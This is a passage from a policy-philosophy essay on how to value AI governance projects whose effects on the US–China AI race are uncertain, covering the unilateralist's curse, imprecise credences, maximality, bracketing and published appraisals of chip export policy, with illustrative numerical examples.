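The possible gain and harm are unequal when a change in the race is easier to reverse in one direction than in the other. A new government can end a pause within weeks, but it can't make engineers forget what they learned in a crash programme, and it may struggle to close the factories and agencies it created. Suppose the audit law could either ease the race by 4 units a year for five years, until a new government repeals it, or provoke a foreign programme that does 4 units of harm a year for ten years. Then g is 20 and h is 40. With a direct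 benefit of 1, the law is worth backing only if p is above 39/60, or 0.65.

The same point favours projects that people can stop. Suppose a law has a direct benefit of 1 and an even chance of a further gain or loss of 20, all spread evenly over ten years. If nobody can repeal it, its expected value is 1. If the legislature can tell after a year that the law is making the race worse, and repeal ends its effects, the loss in the bad case is only 1.9. The good case is still worth 21, so the expected value rises to 9.55. A law that expires unless legislators renew it may allow this kind of reversal, but a threat briefing can't, because officials will remember what they heard.

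Restraint can also lead to irreversible losses. If careful developers slow down and a reckless rival builds superintelligence first, the rival's mistakes could permanently harm everyone. If it succeeds, its power could also be permanent. Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly because he feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, given how much such a system could help a regime coerce and manipulate people, but they add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

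*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that decision-makers who see coming second as infinitely bad will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. An assessor shouldn't use infinite losses in her own calculation. If she makes one loss infinite, it decides every case regardless of the evidence, and if she makes both infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. With finite values, she can compare the probabilities. A law might lower the chance of losing control of AI by one percentage point and raise the chance of permanent foreign domination by half a point. That law helps if she considers the two outcomes equally bad, and does harm if she considers domination more than twice as bad.

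### Projects launched by optimists

The people who launch a project are usually those who think most highly of it. In a 2016 paper, philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the *unilateralist's curse*, which can arise when several well-meaning groups could each take the same step alone. Each group estimates the step's value, and some estimates are too high. If each group acts whenever its own estimate is positive, the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

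Suppose, for example, that five foundations are each considering whether to pay for the same threat briefing, whose true value is minus 1. Their estimates are right on average but vary independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Each foundation has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that the briefing is worthwhile, and there is an 84% chance that at least one will, although none of them is careless. If they agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of funding the briefing would fall to 17%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which groups in this position share their reasons, defer to one another or otherwise hold back from acting alone.

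The curse affects p because an assessor often learns about a project from somebody who has decided to launch it. Suppose that good and bad race effects are equally likely at first, and that each foundation independently judges the direction correctly 70% of the time and launches the briefing if it expects a good effect. If only one foundation could launch it, a launch raises p to 0.7. If five could, at least one would launch almost every good briefing but also 83% of the bad ones, so a launch raises p to only about 0.55. If the assessor also learns that the other four considered the briefing and declined, p falls to about 0.07, far below the break-even figure of 0.475.

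So the curse doesn't by itself push p below one half. In this example, a launch is still weak evidence in the project's favour when nothing is known about the other foundations. The danger is in taking the launcher's confidence at face value, and this applies equally to its estimates of the direct benefit and of g. The refusals would also be weaker evidence if all four foundations had relied on the same mistaken report, since they would then be little more than one opinion.

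Acting alone can also do good that others have overlooked. Rendall and colleagues fear that the least cautious AI developer will determine the outcome for everyone, but they also argue that if one state learned how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and shared the method, others would probably adopt it.

If any participant can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides whether it goes ahead, and good projects may fail. A foundation can fund a threat briefing without asking anyone, but a verification agreement needs both governments' consent. An assessor needs to know who else could have launched a project and who could have stopped it before adjusting p for its supporters' optimism.

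## Choosing when no single probability is justified: maximality and bracketing

Even after adjusting for supporters' optimism, an assessor may be able to say only that p, the probability that the race effect is good, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose again that the audit law has a direct benefit of 1 and would improve or worsen the race by 20 units. Its total expected value is then

1 + 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 19

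which is −3 when p is 0.4 and 5 when p is 0.6. If her evidence doesn't favour any value of p within that range, she can't say whether the law is worth backing.

### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think she shouldn't settle on one number. They represent her beliefs with *imprecise credences*, the set of all probability functions that fit her evidence. One function in her set gives p as 0.4, another gives 0.47, and each implies a different expected value for the law.

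*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for modelling beliefs with a set of probability functions. One is DiGiovanni's objection that any exact figure would be arbitrary. The other is that thin evidence is compatible with many probability functions, so a set reflects the evidence better than any single member does.

A defender of precise credences can reply that an assessor who is uncertain about p can still average over its possible values. If she treats every value from 0.4 to 0.6 as equally likely, her average is 0.5 and the law is worth 1. But if she leans slightly towards the lower values and her average is 0.47, the law is worth −0.2. Choosing how to spread her belief over the range is as hard as choosing p was. Kollin and colleagues consider it close to incoherent to admit that exact credences are arbitrary and then demand exact credences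 about those credences.

### Maximality and its rivals

Someone with a set of probability functions can't maximise expected value, because each function gives a different answer. *Maximality* is the rule that an option is permissible unless another option has higher expected value under every function in the set. Under some functions, backing the audit law is better than doing nothing, and under others it is worse, so maximality permits both.

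This does not make the two options equal. If the direct benefit rose from 1 to 1.5, the range would run from −2.5 to 5.5, and both options would still be permissible. Someone with imprecise credences can therefore fail the sweetening test without being confused, because a small bonus moves both ends of the range but leaves zero inside it.

Maximality does forbid some choices. Suppose a second draft of the law has the same race effect and a direct benefit of 2. The second draft is better than the first by one unit whatever p is, so the assessor may back the second or do nothing, but she may not back the first, even if she never learns which way the law pushes the race.

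Other rules lead to different choices. Suppose she can back the audit law, do nothing, or back another project with the same direct benefit and exactly the opposite race effect.

| Option | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit law | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Opposite project | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality permits all three options, since none beats another in every column. The *liberal rule* permits an option only if it is best on at least one function in the set. This excludes doing nothing, because one of the two projects is always worth at least 1. The *maxmin rule* requires the option with the highest worst case, which is doing nothing.

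In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares these rules and concludes that none is better than maximality overall. He objects that maxmin makes people act as though the worst estimate for each option were correct. Maxmin's verdict also depends on which option is uncertain. If backing the law were certain to be worth 0 and doing nothing were worth between −5 and 3, backing the law would still be between 3 worse and 5 better than doing nothing, but maxmin would now require backing it.

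Mogensen's objection to the liberal rule concerns people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, so the liberal rule forbids having both, while maximality allows it. Mogensen thinks having both may well be reasonable.

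Maximality has a serious weakness when choices come one after another. In an example from Adam Elga, which Mogensen discusses, someone is offered two bets on the same event. One wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other has the reverse payoffs. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but if the probability of the event is imprecise enough, maximality permits refusing each. A foundation could make the same mistake with the two projects in the table. If their effects add together, funding both is worth 2 whatever p is, but a foundation that considers each proposal separately may turn both down. It should therefore consider projects with opposite race effects together. The same practical lesson follows from Thornley's case of tossing a coin between two such projects.

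### Mogensen's conclusion and the replies to it

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on a treat for a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500, according to an estimate he quotes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argues that a donor who cares only about the overall good, has imprecise credences and follows maximality need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation.

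His reason is that long-term effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value. Bednets have an uncertain effect on population size, which Greaves also discusses. That effect could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh the lives saved now.

The same reasoning applies to governance projects, even without effects thousands of years away. A race effect that could plausibly occur within a decade is enough to make the audit law's total negative.

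Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that anyone's credences must be so spread out. Philosophers have no accepted account of how wide a range given evidence supports. James Joyce has a counterexample to one proposal, that the range should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. In his example, you draw a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another equally biased towards the other. Your coin's chance of heads could be almost anything, but your credence in heads should be exactly 0.5. An assessor could defend a p of 0.5 in the same way if she knew that a rival's possible responses came in matched pairs, but the mirror test suggests that they don't for the four example projects.

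Mogensen relies on the intuition that our evidence about long-term effects is too ambiguous for a narrower range, and says the burden of proof is on people who disagree. Greaves and MacAskill disagree, at least about efforts aimed directly at the far future. In a 2021 paper that Kollin and colleagues quote, they take no position on whether imprecise credences are ever required, but doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for such efforts. They don't think a reasonable set of probability functions would include even one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They find this less clear than the claim that nobody should hold such a pessimistic view as a single precise credence.

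Kollin and colleagues reply that this is too confident, because attempts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. They cite Simon Friederich, who points out that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a bioweapon. They also argue that the set should be wide because there is no principled way to assign a probability to possibilities nobody has thought of.

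Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right about AI risk work in general, an assessor can't assume that any particular project is beneficial. A portfolio can do good on average while one of its threat briefings does harm. She needs evidence about the lower end of her range for p. If she could rule out every value below 0.48, the audit law would be worth between 0.2 and 5, and maximality would require her to back it over doing nothing. A study of how rivals responded to similar laws might justify ruling those values out, but a general argument for narrower ranges would not establish where hers should begin.

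### Bracketing

Many people feel that Mogensen's donor should still choose the bednets, since the nets clearly help the children who sleep under them. Kollin and colleagues developed *bracketing* to explain this intuition. It bases a choice on the beneficiaries (people, or whatever else the good and bad effects happen to) for whom one can tell which option is better, and sets the others aside. Kollin and colleagues present bracketing as an alternative to maximising total expected value, so they don't need to claim that the effects they set aside cancel out.

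Their example has three beneficiaries: a child whom bednets would save, a child who would get a wish, and future generations. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she pays for bednets.

| Beneficiary | Expected value of bednets | Expected value of the wish | Which is better? |
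|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Bednets |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 | The wish |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 | Unclear |
| All three together | −60 to 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Maximality permits either gift. Bracketing sets future generations aside and compares the gifts on the two children alone. Bednets win by 10 to 1.

Bracketing has two versions. In *bottom-up bracketing*, the assessor considers each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *top-down bracketing*, she looks for groups of beneficiaries whose combined effects give a clear answer and that can't be enlarged without losing it. She then chooses the option that is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. Both versions give the same answer about the bednets because the largest group with a clear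 answer is the two children.

They disagree when effects are unclear for each person separately but clear for several people together. Suppose an assessor must choose between two drafts of a treaty and has no idea how likely a rival is to sign, but knows the probability is the same for both. This is the paper's example with names and a setting added.

| | If the rival signs | If the rival refuses |
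|---|---|---|
| Draft A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cleo 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cleo 10 |
| Draft B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cleo 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cleo 0 |

Draft A is better for Ann. It is better for Ben only if the probability of signing is above 2/3, and for Cleo only if that probability is below 1/3, so the bottom-up procedure drops Ben and Cleo and chooses A. But B is worth 20 units in total and A only 11, whatever the rival does. Choosing A therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option with a better total in every state of the world is better overall. Top-down bracketing chooses B because B is clearly better for the three people taken together, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer this procedure.

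*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the competition, defends choosing A. Ann can object to B because it is worse for her, but neither Ben nor Cleo can object to A, given how little anyone knows about the rival. The paper argues that if our reasons to do good come from individual people, we should work out which option each person's prospects support before adding anything up. Clifton, one of the judges, called the case compelling.

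It is less compelling as a guide to policy. The assessor knows that choosing A will deprive either Ben or Cleo of 20 units, and ignores the loss only because she can't say which will bear it. Most victims of a more dangerous race would be people nobody can name in advance, so a rule that ignores losses to unidentified people would miss much of the harm she is trying to assess.

The top-down version is awkward in its own way, because dividing an assessment between teams can change the recommendation. Suppose the treaty also affects Dan, who is in the same position as Ann. One team assesses the drafts for Ann and Ben, and another for Cleo and Dan. The first team finds that only Ann's interests are clear, the second finds that only Dan's are, and both recommend A. A single team assessing all four would find that B is better by 20 to 12. The authors accept this result, because Ben's and Cleo's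 interests amount to a clear reason only in combination. A foundation that used top-down bracketing would therefore have to assess everyone affected together and couldn't just combine its departments' recommendations.

Top-down bracketing can also fail to settle a choice. Suppose stricter chip enforcement is certain to help people under surveillance by 1 to 5 units and certain to harm hospitals that lose computing power by 1 to 5 units. The effect on the first group favours enforcement and the effect on the second counts against it, but it is unclear whether the combined effect is good or bad. An assessor who follows the procedure may therefore choose either way.

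### Cycles

Both versions can rank three options in a circle. The following example uses the same numbers as one in the paper. As before, the rival's probability of signing could be anything.

| | If the rival signs | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | People now 2, later people 2 | People now 2, later people 10 |
| Policy B | People now 1, later people 20 | People now 1, later people 2 |
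| Policy C | People now 0, later people 10 | People now 0, later people 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for later people, so the assessor sets later people aside and chooses A because it is better for people alive now. For the same reason, she chooses B over C. But C is better than A for later people whatever the rival does, and they gain more than people alive now would lose, so she chooses C over A. Her choices form a circle because she sets later people aside in the first two comparisons but counts them in the third.

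Someone with such preferences may end up with a worse policy than one she could have kept. Suppose the assessor has policy A and is offered three swaps in turn: A for a slightly worse version of A, A for B, and A for C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C. At the second offer she would therefore take B, which she prefers to C. So at the first offer she must choose between the worse version of A and ending up with B. She prefers even the worse version of A to B, so she accepts it, though she could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

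Kollin and colleagues answer by applying bracketing to whole plans. The assessor first discards any plan that would at some point have her take an option when another plan still open to her has a higher expected total on every probability function. This rules out both the plan of keeping A and the plan of taking its worse version, because C has a higher expected total than either. The remaining plans lead to B or C, and bracketing selects B. She therefore never trades an option for a strictly worse version of it. The drawback is that she sometimes acts against what bracketing would recommend if only two options were available. Here she ends up with B, although bracketing would recommend the worse version of A if the choice were only between those two.

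When all three policies are available, the paper suggests a rule that permits every member of the circle but excludes inferior copies of them. It also suggests that bracketing can be a theory about what to choose, without implying that one outcome is better than another. These answers protect the assessor from obvious losses, but she still has no guidance about which of the three policies to adopt.

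The authors are less confident in their rule for choices that involve gathering information. It may not recommend research that would let an assessor include people whom she now has to set aside, even when the research seems plainly worthwhile. This is a substantial drawback for race effects, because for the audit law at even odds, learning the direction of the race effect before deciding would be worth 9.5 units, nearly ten times the direct benefit.

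### Does an unclear effect give no reason at all?

Philosopher Brian Hedden's objection to the main principle of bottom-up bracketing also applies to the top-down version. If it is unclear which option is better for Ben, the options aren't exactly tied for him, so a reason from Ann need not settle the matter. The sweetening test relies on the same idea.

Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes what it needs to prove. They claim that if we can't tell which option is better for someone, that person gives us no reason to choose either, and that this is the right way to weigh reasons. Someone who accepts bracketing can therefore sometimes choose based on the direct benefit alone, without claiming that race effects cancel out in expectation. If Hedden is right, an unclear race effect still counts, and the direct benefit settles the choice only when it is large enough.

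DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors, has doubts too. In a passage that Impartial Partially quotes, he says he still cares about the effects he has set aside. They seem to give him reasons on each side that he can't weigh, so he doesn't feel the same moral urgency as he would if they cancelled out. Impartial Partially answers that a 50–50 gamble also involves possible effects on both sides, and nobody thinks this weakens the reason to save a life. But DiGiovanni's unease seems reasonable, because in the gamble we know that the expected difference between the options is the life saved, while in a case of bracketing we don't know the expected difference.

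### People and causal channels

Kollin and colleagues set aside *beneficiaries*, whereas an assessor who values a project only for its direct benefit sets aside a *causal channel*, meaning all the effects the project has through the race, whoever they affect. The two methods can give different answers because the race affects people alive now as well as people born later.

Suppose that the audit law's direct benefit of 1 falls entirely on people alive now, and treat them as one beneficiary and all later people as another. The race effect is still 20 units either way, and p is still between 0.4 and 0.6. If people now bear only 2 of the 20 units, their total runs from

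1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 to 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4

The 0.2 is the difference between the probabilities of a good and a bad effect at either end of the range. The law is clearly better for people now, while its effect on later people is unclear, so both versions of bracketing favour the law. If people now instead bear 10 of the 20 units, the law's total effect on them ranges from −1 to 3. It is then unclear whether the law is better for either group or for the two together, so bracketing gives no verdict.

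| Race effect on people now | Their total | Result of bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Back the law |
| ±5 | 0 to 2 | Back the law (only just) |
| ±10 | −1 to 3 | No verdict |
| ±20 | −3 to 5 | No verdict |

Ignoring the race effect gives the same answer in every row, because the direct benefit is always 1. Bracketing gives that answer only when people alive now bear no more than a quarter of the race effect. For a project with a direct benefit of 0.2, such as a modest programme of verification research, the limit is a twentieth.

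How much of a race effect falls on people alive today depends largely on when dangerous AI arrives. If the most dangerous stage is a century away, nearly everyone affected has yet to be born. If it begins within a few years and lasts months, as in Gan's model, most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are already alive, including the people the auditors protected. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing generally favours helping people in the near future, because we can usually tell what is better for them, but an AI race may be an exception.

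DiGiovanni warns against reading bracketing as permission to count only first-order effects, the ones that occur early in a causal chain. An option may look better for some people if we count only those effects, but whether it is better for them may be unclear once we include the rest. It may also be clearly better for people it affects only through a long causal chain. Clifton likewise says that bracketing wouldn't excuse anyone from thinking about knock-on effects, since these help determine who stays in the comparison.

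### Choosing the units

Treating everyone alive now as a single beneficiary was a simplification that affects the result. In the earlier case where people now bear 10 units of the race effect, suppose there are ten of them, each bearing 1. If the whole direct benefit goes to one woman, whom the auditors save from a dangerous pathogen, her total runs from 0.8 to 1.2, while each of the others' totals runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Bottom-up bracketing counts only her total and favours the law. Top-down bracketing agrees, because every group with a clear answer includes her and does better with the law. If the ten people instead share the same direct benefit equally, with the total risk unchanged, each person's total runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and neither version gives a verdict.

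An assessor who brackets person by person will tend to favour projects that help a few people a great deal over projects that help many people slightly. This fits some ethical views, but it comes from the choice of units, not from the race.

People born later are harder to treat as individuals, because which of them come to exist depends on small changes such as the traffic around a hearing. Clifton explains the problem in a passage that Impartial Partially quotes. If never existing counts as zero welfare, the audit law is better for the happy people who would exist only if it passed and worse for those who would exist only if it failed. Because of this conflict, bracketing by person would leave the assessor undecided about almost everything.

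Clifton considers using regions of space and time instead. A given region a thousand years from now might contain a happy person whether the law passes or fails, and nobody can say whether passing it makes that more or less likely, so the assessor sets that region aside. This approach gives the verdicts the theory was meant to produce. But Clifton doubts that it has a good moral basis, since regions don't seem to matter morally in themselves.

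Impartial Partially prefers to keep individual people and deny that someone who never exists has a welfare level of zero. A person who would be miserable can still give us a reason not to bring her into existence. Where such reasons conflict with benefits to someone alive now, Impartial Partially accepts that either choice may be permissible. This position is coherent, but it makes bracketing less useful to an assessor whose project could affect whether billions of people ever live.

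### Could an assessor bracket a channel?

Mathematically, the units don't have to be people. Kollin and colleagues suggest that others could adapt the theory to states of the world, events, reasons or moral theories. Since a project's total value is its direct benefit plus its race effect, an assessor could treat these two effects as the units. The direct benefit is clear and the race effect isn't, so she would ignore the race effect and back any project with a positive direct benefit.

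However, the assessor's verdict can depend on how she divides the effects into channels, even if her beliefs stay the same. DiGiovanni raised this problem for bracketing effects in general. Suppose she is confident that the audit law will do 2 units of harm by delaying careful developers while others continue, but is unsure about its other race effects, whose expected value could be anywhere from −2 to 6. The race effect as a whole is then between −4 and 4, as in the main example. If she treats the race as one channel, she sets it aside and backs the law for its direct benefit of 1. If she treats the delay as a separate channel, she sets aside only the other race effects and opposes the law, because 1 − 2 = −1.

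To avoid this, she would need a reason to treat the whole race as one unit. She might call it a natural category because all its effects pass through the speed or carelessness of competition. But the evidence is much clearer for some mechanisms than for others, and grouping them would discard what she knows about the clearer ones. She would also have to guard against choosing a grouping because it suits her politics.

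Bracketing by person is better than bracketing by channel because people are the ones who gain or lose. The woman whom the auditors save from a pathogen could later die in an accident caused by a more frantic race. If the race effect is large enough to make it unclear whether the law is good for her overall, an assessor can't claim the law is for her sake by counting only her protection from the pathogen. If the race effect on the people who benefit directly is small, the direct benefit already determines the verdict under bracketing by person, so the assessor doesn't need to bracket by channel.

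Bracketing by state of the world doesn't justify ignoring race effects either. Suppose she separates states in which the law changes the race from states in which it doesn't. The law's value is unclear if it changes the race and 1 if it doesn't, so she sets aside the states in which it does and backs the law. But if she divides those states by whether the race improves or worsens, the law is worth 21 if it improves and −19 if it worsens. Both values are clear, so she can no longer set these states aside, and she still doesn't know how likely each is. She could instead set aside any state whose probability is imprecise, but then she would ignore a danger she is sure has at least a 40% chance of happening.

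DiGiovanni has proposed bracketing moral views. Suppose an assessor gives some weight to maximising total welfare with imprecise credences, and some to a common-sense duty to fix dangerous faults when one can. The first view doesn't settle whether to support the audit law, so she sets it aside and follows the second, which favours the law. This might explain why many people would back audits despite their doubts about the race. But bracketing doesn't allow her to ignore the race in general, because common sense also includes a duty not to provoke conflict recklessly, which would count against some threat briefings.

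A more modest defence would treat leaving out race effects as a rule of thumb. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish between choosing the best act and deciding in a reasonable way, and argue that people who are clueless about the long-term future can use simple decision procedures. On that view, an assessor could value projects by their direct benefit alone because she can't do better with the time and evidence she has. But other rules are just as simple, such as rejecting any project with a plausible route to a much worse race, and to defend her rule over those she would need some evidence that it leads to better choices. She would have to compare how the race developed after governance projects chosen in different ways, and too few projects have run their course to allow that.

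## Does leaving out race effects favour hawkish projects?

Leaving out race effects can save an assessor time on each project, but the objection is that it favours hawkish projects, which seek safety or advantage by strengthening one side against a rival. The main benefit of the threat briefing in example (b) is better security against criminals, which is fairly easy to count, while its main harm, a faster national programme, is a race effect. The main benefit of verification research, example (c), is also a race effect. An assessor who leaves out race effects therefore overrates the briefing and underrates the research.

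People have called AI governance work hawkish before. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden administration to push a "hawkish anti-China agenda". That accusation is about the think tanks' aims, whereas the charge that leaving out race effects favours hawkish projects is about a method of assessment, and could be right even if every assessor who used the method wanted better relations with China.

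### Ranking the four projects twice

An assessor can test whether leaving out race effects favours hawkish projects by ranking the example projects with race effects and then without them. The numbers below are expected values, made up for illustration.

| Project | Benefit outside the race | Benefit through the race | Harm through the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chip enforcement | 2 (fewer chips for surveillance) | 8 (leading developers gain time) | 7 (the rival spends heavily and drops precautions) |
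| (b) Threat briefing | 4 (less theft by criminals) | 2 (a lagging state can't catch up by theft) | 8 (officials fund a faster programme) |
| (c) Verification research | 1 (tools for domestic regulators) | 8 (rivals can agree to slow down) | 3 (one side slows down while the other cheats) |
| (d) Audit law | 5 (auditors find faults before release) | 3 (domestic developers stop skipping tests to keep up) | 4 (foreign developers gain ground) |

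A project's total is the first number plus the second minus the third.

| Project | Everything counted | Race effects left out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Verification research | 6 (1st) | 1 (4th) | −5 |
| (d) Audit law | 4 (2nd) | 5 (1st) | +1 |
| (a) Chip enforcement | 3 (3rd) | 2 (3rd) | −1 |
| (b) Threat briefing | −2 (4th) | 4 (2nd) | +6 |

Leaving out race effects moves verification research from first place to last and the briefing up to second, although the briefing does more harm than good when all effects are counted. Both changes support the charge that the omission favours hawkish projects. But chip enforcement, the other hawkish project, loses value, because the time it gains for the leading developers is also a race effect, and in this example that benefit slightly outweighs the danger of provoking the rival. The audit law, which many hawks oppose, takes first place because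 the objection that it helps foreign developers also concerns the race and is left out.

Leaving out race effects raises a project's estimated value by the harm it does through the race minus the benefit. Two projects swap places when one is ahead on effects outside the race but behind by more on effects through it. The briefing is 3 units ahead of verification research outside the race and 11 behind through it, so the swap doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even if every race effect in the table were only 30% as large, the research would be worth slightly more than the briefing, at 2.5 units against 2.2.

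The swap does depend on the signs of the race effects. A critic who says that the method gets the order wrong must claim that the briefing's net race effect is worse than the research's. Someone who thinks nobody can tell the direction of either effect has no grounds for that claim, but she can still make a weaker objection. When race effects are left out, verification research is worth 1 unit however promising it looks, and a better inspection technique would raise its score only if domestic regulators could use it too. A funder who followed the method for ten years would fund very little of this research without ever concluding that it was a bad idea.

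Some projects are also hard to classify as either hawkish or cooperative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that tighter export controls could help a future verification regime, because fewer countries and data centre operators would need to take part. A funder who supported tighter controls for this reason would be backing a hawkish measure for a cooperative purpose. The project would still score badly if race effects were left out, since neither the controls nor the agreement would have much effect apart from their effect on the race.

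The comparison also assumes that an assessor who includes race effects estimates them fairly, which she may not. Abiri cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on systematic biases towards competitive strategies. An assessor with those biases would overrate the briefing and underrate the audit law. In debates about regulation, people also often bring up the race only to argue against rules. Abiri quotes OpenAI warning the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". An official who keeps hearing such arguments might make less hawkish decisions by ignoring the race and judging the audit law on what auditors find.

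### Counting the lead and leaving out the reaction

Consistent omission means leaving out every race effect, good or bad, for every project. An assessor can easily fail to do this by listing "preserves our lead" as a direct benefit of chip enforcement, then saying that nobody can predict how the rival will react. Both are race effects, so if uncertainty is a reason to leave out the rival's reaction, it is also a reason to leave out the lead.

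An assessor can sort the benefits by asking whether each would remain if the rival kept competing at the same pace and with the same care. Keeping chips away from a surveillance agency would still protect the people it watches. The time gained for safety testing would disappear, because it depends on the rival falling behind. Profits for domestic cloud companies may remain, but much of that gain comes from customers that foreign companies lose, so it counts in full only if she gives her own country's interests more weight.

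Supporters of treaties can make the opposite mistake by counting calmer relations as a direct benefit while calling the loss of a lead too speculative to include. The next table applies both mistakes to the same four projects. The first method counts only each project's benefit outside the race and its effect on the lead, while the second counts only its effect on the competitors' fear and haste.

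| Project | Only the lead counted | Only fear and haste counted |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Chip enforcement | 10 (1st) | −5 (4th) |
| (b) Threat briefing | 6 (2nd) | −4 (3rd) |
| (c) Verification research | −2 (4th) | 9 (1st) |
| (d) Audit law | 1 (3rd) | 8 (2nd) |

The two hawkish projects rank first under one method and last under the other. Either assessor could say that she had merely left out the speculative effects, without having to defend her view of the race.

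When a project's race effects partly offset each other, leaving out only one causes a larger error than leaving out both. Chip enforcement is worth 3 units when all its effects are counted. Leaving out both race effects gives 2, an error of 1, while leaving out only the harm gives 10, an error of 7.

The hawkish version of the mistake is probably easier to make, because analysts can measure a lead in chips or calculations per second but have no comparable unit for a rival government's alarm.

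### How published appraisals treat the race

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, comes close to the first method in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which examines whether Nvidia should be free to sell China the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its best. The analysis estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The benefits it lists for a large advantage are training better American models, supporting more AI companies and running more AI systems, including ones that speed up AI research.

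The analysis does consider one reaction. Supporters of sales argue that American chips would satisfy Chinese demand and so slow China's progress towards making its own. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will support its chipmakers whatever Washington does, and that these companies can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway. This is a serious argument about a race effect, but the main text doesn't consider whether a government so far behind would race harder or drop precautions. The institute set out to assess American competitiveness, so the omission is understandable. But it would be a mistake to count its figures as safety benefits without accounting for the rival's reaction.

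Its companion report, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), is relevant to example (a) because it estimates how smuggling affects America's lead. If the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody broke the ban, it would get 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If smugglers obtained 4% of the chips that American companies planned to make, the advantage would fall to between 11 and 12 times. A campaign for more inspectors could therefore claim that perfect enforcement would nearly triple America's lead. That gain is the race benefit listed as 8 in the first table, expressed in different units, rather than a direct benefit. The campaign would still have to estimate the harm listed as 7 in the same table.

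Both supporters and opponents of chip sales have judged them by their effect on American strength. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes US policy since 2022 as an attempt to keep "as large of a lead as possible". When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would allow H200 sales under certain conditions, it said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would export enough to keep a "fixed, favorable compute advantage". Because people disagree about what preserves the American lead, considering only the lead doesn't determine which chip policy looks best.

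The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because more chips lead to better products, and companies can reinvest the revenue in research. The same process speeds up the leading developers. An assessor who thinks a faster race is more dangerous would have to count the compounding as a harm as well as a benefit.

Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the rush to put AI into military systems. They consider the advantage it supposedly brings over China unproven, and warn that an enemy could exploit flaws in hastily adopted systems, leaving the country that adopted them weaker. If they are right, an assessor who counts only the lead may even mistake a disadvantage for an advantage.

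Other appraisals do include harms through the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement restricting access to the best AI chips and lists further antagonism with China as one of the agreement's drawbacks. It answers that existing export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the agreement would offer a way to loosen the restriction if others could verify China's assurances. This answer rightly compares the proposal with current policy, but it relies on the author's expectation that the current controls will last, and the later decision to allow H200 sales weakens it.

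Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* explains why the charity has supported unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. It gave $100,000 to a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and €115,000 to one on the dangers of combining AI with biology. Most of the benefits it hopes for, such as less suspicion and a path to official negotiations, come through effects on the race. A few, including a larger pool of experts whom governments could hire, would remain even if the race didn't change.

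Founders Pledge also considers that talks could accelerate the race by drawing attention to a rival's AI programme. It replies that both governments already know how much AI matters, which is persuasive for two countries that already compete openly. It also replies that a government with little information will prepare for the worst case, but that argument holds only for a government that has been overestimating its rival. Founders Pledge doesn't give probabilities for any of this, but a reader can see which harms it considered and why it judged the talks worth funding. If it had left out race effects, it would have had to justify the grants by their side benefits.

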